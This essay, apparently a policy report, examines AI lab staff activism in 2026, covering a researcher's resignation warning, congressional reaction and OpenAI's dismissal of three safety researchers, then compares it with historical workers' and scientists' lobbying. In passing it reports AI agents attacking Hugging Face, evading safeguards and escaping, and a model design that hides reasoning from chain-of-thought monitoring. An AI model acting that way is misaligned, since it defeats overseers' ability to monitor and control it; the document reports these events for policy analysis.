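Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and that the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior staff were generally more concerned and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". He said they continued because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported both men's comments.

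Their support made Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs much more credible. A critic could have dismissed a junior researcher who had been there for four months, but Hubinger and Marks led research teams and were still in a position to know. They also had something to lose, although Anthropic's leaders had already said similar things about extinction, so they weren't contradicting company policy. Their support didn't show that the staff were right about the danger. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reported that security experts thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

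Marks said he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely. Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. By the day Anthropic went public, he thought there was too little time left for research and that only political action could slow the companies down.

### The response in Congress

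Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from lab staff and included lawmakers who seldom discuss AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

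Many lawmakers used Coxon's resignation to promote bills they already had. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill to require a kill switch in AI systems, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was working on a bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for quite a while. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill.

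Other events were pushing Congress in the same direction. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI that week, but they asked about its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other attempts to evade safeguards, according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned both resignations and escaping models when she called on Congress to act. In November she added requirements to her FRONTIER Act for AI systems that help build new models, the danger Coxon had described. More than a thousand lab staff had warned of the same danger in July, so his resignation didn't introduce the subject, though it may have made it more urgent.

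Republican leaders hardly reacted. The House had only four working days left before the election, and the Speaker used some of them for a bill about data centres. Some Democrats weren't persuaded either. The most senior Democrat on one committee told Solender "I think he's wrong", and said people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a proposal for a select committee on AI, partly because its members would work to understand the subject.

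The day after the post, California Governor Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. But the state's legislature finishes its work at the end of August in election years, so it had passed the bill before Coxon resigned, and he could at most have influenced Newsom's decision to sign it.

### How the companies used the moment

The companies answered the warnings with safety plans. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Chris Lehane said the company would support California's audit bill. The governor's office announced around the same time that the governor had signed the bill, so OpenAI's support came too late to help it pass. The next day Anthropic said it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases.

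Dario Amodei went further within days by offering to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. He also urged the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. These answers accepted much of Coxon's warning but presented the companies he had called irresponsible as part of the solution.

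Anthropic later gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, so this promise at least led to action. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed actions that look more like the race Coxon described, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a safety policy that no longer commits Anthropic to stop on its own. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, such as supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepted that these sacrifices were substantial but thought outside pressures had forced some of them.

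### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the Wall Street Journal disclosed it the same day. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had recently expressed alarm in public, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

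OpenAI began its investigation after a September news article about the design of GPT-6 Astra, which was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning less visible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that the company suspected a leak. Security staff asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent disappearing Signal messages to an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

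| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they lose their jobs? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | They had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests |
| Were their outside contacts allowed? | They went outside established procedures; many colleagues work with safety groups without trouble | The contacts were part of their work, and board members and executives knew about them |
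| Did they leak model designs? | It suspected that they had | They were not the source of the article |
| What proof is there? | A "pattern of misconduct", which it won't describe | They never received a written explanation |
| What happens to those who remain? | Staff debate safety every day and may criticise the company | Former colleagues are afraid to speak |

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond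 what the letter described, and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

OpenAI had a real secret to protect, and Anthropic also barred its staff from sharing model architectures with METR because it thought the architectures were likely to leak. Disappearing messages would also have made it hard for OpenAI to check what the researchers had disclosed. But people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so using it doesn't show what a message contained. Korbak says in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that nobody told him what he had disclosed or when. If so, he would be unable to answer the accusation.

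It looks suspicious that all three were outspoken, but safety researchers who speak out often also work with outside auditors, so a genuine investigation of leaks to a safety group would probably have reached them first. OpenAI's treatment of other employees who mishandled similar information would be better evidence. If it kept those who had never criticised it, the safety advocacy probably contributed to the dismissals.

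An earlier case may explain why the company has said so little. OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for complaining to the board about security. thezvi thinks OpenAI looked worse because it told Aschenbrenner the specific charge, which could have taught the company to be vague. He also accepts that OpenAI may have good legal and practical reasons for not giving details. An independent lawyer could read the investigation file and report whether the evidence supports the charge, without publishing any model designs.

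The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and let its researchers talk openly with other safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed, but thezvi pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI has since run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. The dismissals therefore didn't end outside oversight, though the researchers had feared they might.

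Dismissals may make outside audits less useful. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang worries employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This is also a problem for legislators who rely on outside audits, because auditors learn much less if staff will only repeat what managers have approved. SB 53 protects reports to officials and certain colleagues but doesn't mention private auditors, so a bill that requires audits would work better if it also protected the people auditors interview.

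According to Mediafax, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and called its risk culture inadequate. The dismissals caught lawmakers' attention, but no lawsuit, official inquiry or settlement over them appears to have become public by early December.

### Testimony

Former staff can also testify to legislators under oath. In September 2024 Saunders told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Only an insider could supply such a specific, first-hand account, and senators could ask the company about it. Former employees of Google and Meta testified at the same hearing.

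Eight months later, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers people who report security lapses like these. Saunders had asked senators for whistleblower protection, so the provision plausibly came from his testimony, but other former staff had been making similar complaints.

Current employees who testify to Congress are usually executives. Saunders and Kokotajlo reminded Newsom that Altman had asked Congress for government intervention in 2023, a year before his company opposed SB 1047. An executive can commit the company to a position, but has less reason than a former engineer to disclose facts that embarrass it.

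Current and recently departed lab staff testified together before the New York City Council about AI risks on 5 October 2026, four days after OpenAI dismissed three researchers. No provision is known to have come from the hearing. The city has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, but can set safety conditions for the AI systems it buys.

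## How workers and scientists in other industries lobbied on safety rules

Miners, cigarette makers, physicists and biologists lobbied over the safety of their own work long before AI lab staff testified to legislators. The coal miners' record suggests that workers back rules that protect themselves and resist rules that protect outsiders but threaten their own jobs. The other cases test this pattern because they differ in who was in danger and in what the workers stood to lose from a rule.

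| Case | Who bore the danger | What a rule would cost the workers | Channel | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety, 1969 | Miners | Little, unless unsafe mines closed | Strikes and lobbying | Federal safety act |
| Coal and the climate, from 1997 | Everyone, especially later generations | Their jobs | Union lobbying and a lawsuit | No US ratification of the Kyoto treaty; limits on power plants never took effect |
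| Smoking at work, from 1984 | Smokers and their colleagues | Jobs in tobacco; almost nothing in other trades | A joint committee with manufacturers | Most state bills failed |
| Smoking on aircraft, 1987 to 1990 | Cabin crew and passengers | Almost nothing | Union lobbying | Federal ban |
| Atomic energy, 1945 to 1946 | Everyone | Little under civilian control | Testimony, lobbying and the press | Atomic Energy Act |
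| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Laboratory workers and the public | A few months' delay | A published letter | Research guidelines in 1976, no statute |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | The same people | Delays, fines and outside control | Lobbying by scientific societies | No federal law |
| Project Maven, 2018 | People in war zones | Almost nothing | A staff letter and resignations | No law; Google let a contract lapse |

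### Coal miners and the 1969 safety act

In November 1968 an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia. Afterward Tony Boyle, the president of the United Mine Workers of America, defended the company's safety record. Many of his members also had black lung, an incurable disease that miners get from breathing coal dust, and West Virginia didn't compensate them for it. In February 1969 miners in the state began walking out without the union's approval. By March about 40,000 were on strike, and they went back only after the legislature passed a bill to compensate black lung victims.

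Congress passed a national law that December. According to the federal mine safety agency's summary, *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, the law required four inspections a year of every underground mine and let inspectors close a mine when they found a life-threatening hazard. Companies faced fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones. The act also limited coal dust and gave federal benefits to miners with black lung.

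MSHA calls the Farmington explosion the flashpoint for reform, while *A Scourge Returns*, an account of black lung in Appalachia, credits the strike. The explosion alone probably wouldn't have been enough. After a 1951 disaster killed 119 miners in Illinois, Congress passed a law so full of loopholes that President Truman denounced it as he signed it, according to e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia. Lobbying by coal operators had seriously weakened every earlier attempt. The strike is the most obvious difference between the two cases, although doctors had also learned much more about black lung by 1969.

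Miners had a strong personal reason to want the law. Accidents killed 260 of them in 1970, or about 1 in 550. At that rate, a miner had roughly a 5% chance of dying in an accident during a 30-year career. Black lung also affected around a third of those who had worked underground for more than 25 years. By 2014 deaths had fallen to 16 a year, while the workforce had shrunk by only about a fifth. Most of the fall in deaths therefore came from safer work, though the industry's move to surface mines, where accidents are rarer, also contributed.

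Boyle, the miners' official representative, was closer to the company than to the strikers, so a legislator who relied on him would have badly misjudged what miners wanted. A lab's lobbyist may be a similarly poor guide to its engineers' opinions.

### Coal miners and climate rules

The same union opposed rules to limit climate change. It lobbied against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases that the United States never ratified. In 2015 it sued to block federal limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and the limits never took effect. Miners will suffer from climate change like everyone else, but each would get only a tiny share of the benefit from such rules and could lose a job and a pension.

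The political scientist Matto Mildenberger explains in *Carbon Captured* (2020) why this opposition had so much effect. He compared the United States, Australia and Norway and found that polluting industries have what he calls double representation, because business groups lobby for them within right-wing parties and industrial unions do so within left-wing parties. Whichever side wins an election, someone in the governing party wants to protect those industries. AI labs have no large unions to do this, but people who made fortunes in AI fund candidates in both American parties.

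The Kyoto Protocol would have struggled in the Senate even without the miners' opposition. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Senators from coal states had to consider many groups, including the miners' union.

In April 2021 the union softened its position, saying it could accept a move away from coal if the government paid for new jobs and supported miners who lost theirs. That December it publicly urged Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia to reconsider his opposition to a large climate and spending bill, which included money for black lung benefits and incentives to build factories in coal areas. Its objection therefore seems to have been mostly about who would pay, although it also kept asking for technology that would let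 power stations go on burning coal.

### Unions and the tobacco industry

In 1984 the tobacco workers' union and the Tobacco Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, set up the Tobacco Industry Labor Management Committee. *Political Coalitions for Mutual Advantage* (Balbach, Barbeau and colleagues, 2005) draws on internal industry documents and finds that the institute relied on the committee's unions to oppose smoke-free workplace rules. It concludes that the committee succeeded partly because it also served the unions' interests.

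The committee's material presented cigarette taxes as unfair to poorer workers, and smoking restrictions as changes that managers should have to negotiate with unions. It seldom defended smoking itself. One booklet warned workers that employers might use smoking rules to avoid fixing other hazards, because "a boss is still a boss". *Buying Innocence by Association* (Levin, 1988) reported that the booklet carried the seals of five unions but not the seal of the Tobacco Institute, which had paid for it.

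Fear for jobs explains why the tobacco workers' union joined, since 17,000 of its 135,000 members worked in the industry. But it doesn't explain why the four unions representing machinists, carpenters, sheet metal workers, and firemen and oilers opposed smoking rules. Levin found that fewer than one in 200 of their members worked in tobacco. The rest had no tobacco jobs to lose, and the rules would have protected many of them from other people's smoke at work.

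Money may have helped bring them in. The Tobacco Institute paid for a joint venture between sheet metal workers and their employers to train people to inspect ventilation. If companies dealt with smoke by improving ventilation instead of banning smoking, sheet metal workers would get the work. The venture had received about $100,000 by early 1988 and eventually received more than $6 million. The industry also gave at least $221,500 to the Coalition of Labor Union Women, whose members came from many trades.

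But the main American union federation had opposed smoke-free workplace policies as early as 1980, four years before the committee existed. An official of the tobacco workers' union told Levin that labour was using the industry's money to make arguments it had always made. He was probably right about taxes, which unions had long criticised when they fell more heavily on the poor. The money could still have led unions to speak out more on these subjects than they otherwise would have, and because it was often secret, legislators couldn't take it into account.

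The institute's internal memos are imperfect evidence of how well this worked. In one, the institute claimed to have influenced the choice of a new director at a tax campaign group, but the group's previous director called the claim ridiculous. By the institute's own count, states passed 54 of the 468 bills against its interests in 1986. Most bills fail anyway, so this count doesn't show how many the institute helped defeat.

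The alliance didn't last. Levenstein, Delaurier and colleagues (2005) found in *Labor and the Tobacco Institute's Labor Management Committee in New York State* that most New York unions had come to support anti-tobacco policies by the late 1990s. Public-sector unions, which generally favoured those policies, had become larger and more influential, and evidence of tobacco's dangers had grown. Levenstein and colleagues add that the committee had left unions and health campaigners suspicious of each other, which kept the two groups from working together for two decades.

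Some flight attendants had been asking for smoke-free cabins since 1966. In 1986 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated that a full-time attendant was exposed to about as much smoke as someone living with a pack-a-day smoker. The attendants' union endorsed a complete smoking ban the next year. Attendants sat in the House of Representatives while members debated a smoking ban on flights of up to two hours, which both the airlines and the tobacco companies opposed. It passed by 198 votes to 193, and in 1990 Congress extended the ban to nearly all domestic flights.

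In Ireland, a union for restaurant and pub workers became the main advocate of a workplace smoking ban, according to Brecher, a labour historian. Publicans had warned that a ban would cost jobs, but workers who spent every shift in the smoke were apparently willing to take that risk.

### When the employer organises the lobbying

Some workers lobby because their managers ask them to. In 2012 the coal company Murray Energy closed an Ohio mine for a day so that Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, could hold a rally there. The miners lost a day's pay. Managers had told them attendance was mandatory, though the company said it had forced nobody to go.

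In *Politics at Work* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez measured how common such requests are. In a telephone survey of just over 1,000 American workers that he commissioned in 2015, about a quarter said their managers had contacted them about politics. In a separate survey of about 500 company managers, nearly half said their firms tried to mobilise workers. Managers considered mobilising workers among their most effective ways of influencing policy.

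The two figures measure different things. If a company emailed only its senior staff, it would count fully in the managers' survey, but most of its workers would truthfully say nobody had contacted them. Both figures also include some fairly harmless messages, such as reminders to vote, but some workers said the messages had warned of lost jobs or shorter hours.

A letter organised by a manager is poor evidence of what workers think. The miners at Romney's rally may well have agreed with him about coal, but their attendance wasn't evidence that they did. A legislator who receives a hundred similar letters from a company's employees would do better to ask who drafted them and whether anyone recorded who signed.

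Hertel-Fernandez argued that employers have more power to enlist workers in lobbying when those workers are afraid of losing their jobs. Leading AI researchers could easily refuse, since rival labs want to hire them. But an employer that pays in shares doesn't need to threaten anyone, because many staff will see a reason to oppose a bill if managers tell them it would lower the share price.

### The atomic scientists

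Leo Szilard was a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In July 1945 he collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. The petition went through official channels, and President Truman apparently never saw it. Szilard and his colleagues couldn't appeal to the public because the project was secret.

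After the war, atomic scientists could lobby Congress. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, written largely by War Department lawyers, to create a commission with sweeping control over atomic research. The bill would have allowed military officers to run the commission, and scientists who broke its security rules could have been imprisoned for up to ten years. May's committee planned to finish its hearings in one day.

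Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York had already begun to form local associations, which joined together that autumn and opened an office in Washington. They wrote to newspapers, briefed members of Congress and explained nuclear physics to the public. Under this pressure, May held a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative bill that gave control to civilians, and the physicist Edward Condon advised his committee. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, based on McMahon's bill, in August 1946.

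The scientists were divided over the May-Johnson bill. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the most famous people on the project, initially supported it, mainly because they wanted research to resume quickly. Most of the opposition came from less prominent colleagues. Some of Truman's own officials also disliked the bill, and McMahon wanted his new Senate committee to control the subject. The scientists' opposition probably delayed the bill long enough for these allies to organise.

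The atomic scientists who opposed the May-Johnson bill had mixed motives. They believed that atomic weapons endangered everyone, and many wanted an international body to control them. But they also wanted to publish their work and return to normal university life, and the bill threatened both. Opposing military control therefore served their own interests as well as the public's. They gave up almost no money by doing so, because they were on government or university salaries and had no financial stake in the bomb.

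The law gave the scientists less than they had hoped for. They had influenced who controlled atomic energy much more than what the government did with it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating the bill, and the final act imposed strict secrecy, with a possible death sentence for anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States. The new civilian commission also went on making bombs.

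### The biologists who changed their minds

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

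About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines didn't cover private companies, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to fill that gap. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists.

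Many biologists then lobbied against the bills. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated much of the campaign, and 137 scientists at a conference that June signed a letter warning Congress that it was about to overregulate. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, became one of the fiercest critics of regulation. Some biologists would accept a mild federal law, partly because it could override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council had suspended some experiments at Harvard. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September, and Congress passed none of the bills.

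The biologists officially cited new experiments, which suggested that the weakened laboratory bacterium most of them used was very unlikely to survive in the human gut or cause an epidemic, and that bacteria might exchange DNA with other species in nature. This evidence was real, and Kennedy cited some of it when he gave up his bill. Laboratories have since done vast numbers of recombinant DNA experiments without causing any known epidemic.

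The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists presented the reassuring evidence selectively. They concentrated on whether one bacterium could start an epidemic, which had a comforting answer, and paid less attention to the risks for laboratory workers. In 1977 it also became known that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a cloning tool before the NIH certified it, which weakened the argument that scientists could safely regulate themselves.

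The type of rule had also changed, from a short, voluntary pause that biologists designed themselves in 1974 to permanent restrictions, backed by fines, that outsiders were designing in 1977. A biologist whose estimate of the danger hadn't changed might have supported the pause and opposed the law, so the reversal doesn't prove that anyone was insincere.

Few of the lobbyists had money at stake in 1977, but Herbert Boyer, one of Berg's fellow signers, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. His shares were worth more than $60 million when it went public in 1980. Most of his colleagues were defending their research, which suggests that experts can resist regulation strongly without owning equity.

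### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that about 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract (Belfield, 2020).

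Most Google staff stood to lose very little by protesting, so their choice was much easier than that of a coal miner asked to support a carbon limit. Executives had told them that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01% of the company's revenue that year. Even if it had grown to $250 million a year, as projected in some leaked emails, losing it would hardly have affected the value of anyone's shares.

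The protest changed one company's contract but no law. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025 without needing anyone's permission, whereas a coal company has never been able to exempt itself from the 1969 act. Two employees had foreseen this problem in 2018. While protesting against a censored search engine that Google was planning for China, they wrote that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

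### Why professional staff organise, and what weakens them

Staff at technology companies used to protest very rarely. According to Logic, a technology magazine, those at companies like Google had traditionally seen themselves as professionals or entrepreneurs, not as workers. Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* cites a count of one workplace action by US technology workers in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. The count covers many kinds of workers besides software engineers. Journalists became more interested in such protests during those years, so the true increase may be smaller.

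Engineers often begin by protesting the effects of their products and only later turn to their own working conditions. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) assembled a data set of protests at technology companies and found that activism on social issues made labour activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that staff care professionally about doing socially useful work, that protesting together builds trust among them, and that management's response shows them how little control they have. But overbearing managers might provoke both kinds of protest, and a regression can only partly rule that out.

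The Google protests fit this sequence. In November 2018, seven months after the Maven letter, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and Google then stopped forcing full-time staff to take such complaints to private arbitration. If lab staff follow the same course, those who signed letters about AI safety in 2026 may soon make demands about dismissals, secrecy or job losses from automation.

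Belfield gave two reasons for the early successes of AI researchers. They had bargaining power, because employers wanted to hire far more of them than there were. They were also what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Such communities have the most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they agree with each other more than their opponents do.

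He also listed what might weaken them. Universities were training more AI specialists, so companies might find staff easier to replace. Newcomers might not share the outlook of people who had attended the same few conferences for years. As politicians took sides, the terms of debate would become harder to change. He thought the lack of unions and the use of secrecy agreements already weakened them.

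The leading scientists who disagreed publicly over SB 1047 no longer shared a common policy. Google laid off about 12,000 people in January 2023 and dismissed around 50 in 2024 after sit-ins over its work for the Israeli government. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, saw signs that AI workers had resisted less in recent years and that companies were doing more military work with fewer objections. The staff letters of 2026 suggest that the decline in resistance was temporary, or that it didn't extend to worries about catastrophic risk.

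Belfield treated high pay mainly as a sign of bargaining power, but unvested equity can also keep people in their jobs. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. A newer survey could show whether the AI figure has fallen as stock grants have grown.

### How well the pattern holds

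Miners, tobacco workers, flight attendants and Irish bar staff fit the pattern. The machinists and carpenters were exceptions because they opposed rules that would have protected them and had almost no downside for them. Their leaders cared less about smoke than about limiting managers' power and keeping the allies and money the tobacco industry offered. Workers respond to the danger as their organisations describe it, which may differ from the danger they face.

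Scientists and engineers are clearer exceptions to the pattern. The biologists of 1974 restricted their own work to protect other people as well as themselves, and Google's engineers cost their company business to protect strangers abroad. The physicists are a less certain exception because the bill they fought threatened their own freedom.

In these exceptions, the workers gave up little: the biologists lost some months on some experiments, and the engineers lost one small contract. The biologists resisted once the restrictions looked permanent and someone else would set them. Perhaps how much workers stand to lose matters more than whether they or outsiders bear the danger. If so, miners opposed climate rules because the rules threatened their whole livelihood, and they might have accepted a small loss to protect other people.

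Professional values probably matter too. A scientist's standing depends partly on whether colleagues think she works responsibly, and publicly pausing her work can improve it. Miners had no comparable reason to support a carbon limit, which their neighbours would have resented.

Eight cases are too few to settle the question. They are also all well known, and workers who quietly accepted a rule against their own interests to protect outsiders would seldom have become famous for it. These cases may therefore make workers look more selfish than they are.

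### How AI staff differ

Lab staff own part of the companies they want to see regulated. Miners didn't, so a rule could put them out of work but couldn't make them richer by hurting a rival mine. Lab staff can also reduce their stake before Congress votes by selling shares, an option miners didn't have. Share ownership might therefore make lab staff resist costly rules strongly for a few years and less strongly after they sell.

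Their skills should also make regulation easier for them to accept. When a mine closes, miners may find no other well-paid work nearby, but an AI engineer whose project a regulator stops can usually find another job quickly. Researchers who care mainly about building the most powerful systems are an exception. A limit on those systems would threaten their work, as Kennedy's bill seemed to threaten the biologists' work, and changing employers wouldn't help if the limit applied to every lab.

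Few lab staff belong to a union. The 1969 strike shows that workers can win a law without their union's help, and the tobacco committee shows that an industry can recruit unions to its side. But the flight attendants benefited from an organisation that could keep campaigning for years and send people to Congress on the day of a vote. Lab staff who sign a letter have nobody to negotiate amendments for them, so they depend on outside advocacy groups with their own aims. The atomic scientists had the same problem in 1945 and solved it within weeks by creating an association with an office in Washington.

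Lab staff warn of a danger that would fall on everyone, including themselves, which makes the physicists the closest comparison. But after Hiroshima nobody doubted that atomic bombs worked, so the physicists only had to argue about who should control them. Lab staff, like the biologists in 1974, are warning of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and some legislators doubt that it ever will.

The campaign against Kennedy's bill began less than three years after Berg's letter. In July 2026, the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to slow AI development, but most of them have not yet had to say whether they support a law that would stop their own project. The biologists became less worried because of new evidence, while the security incidents of 2026 have probably made lab staff more worried, so lab staff may be less likely to change their minds. The SAFE AI Act would be a good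 test of whether they do, because it would let a federal agency limit how fast the signers' own models improve.
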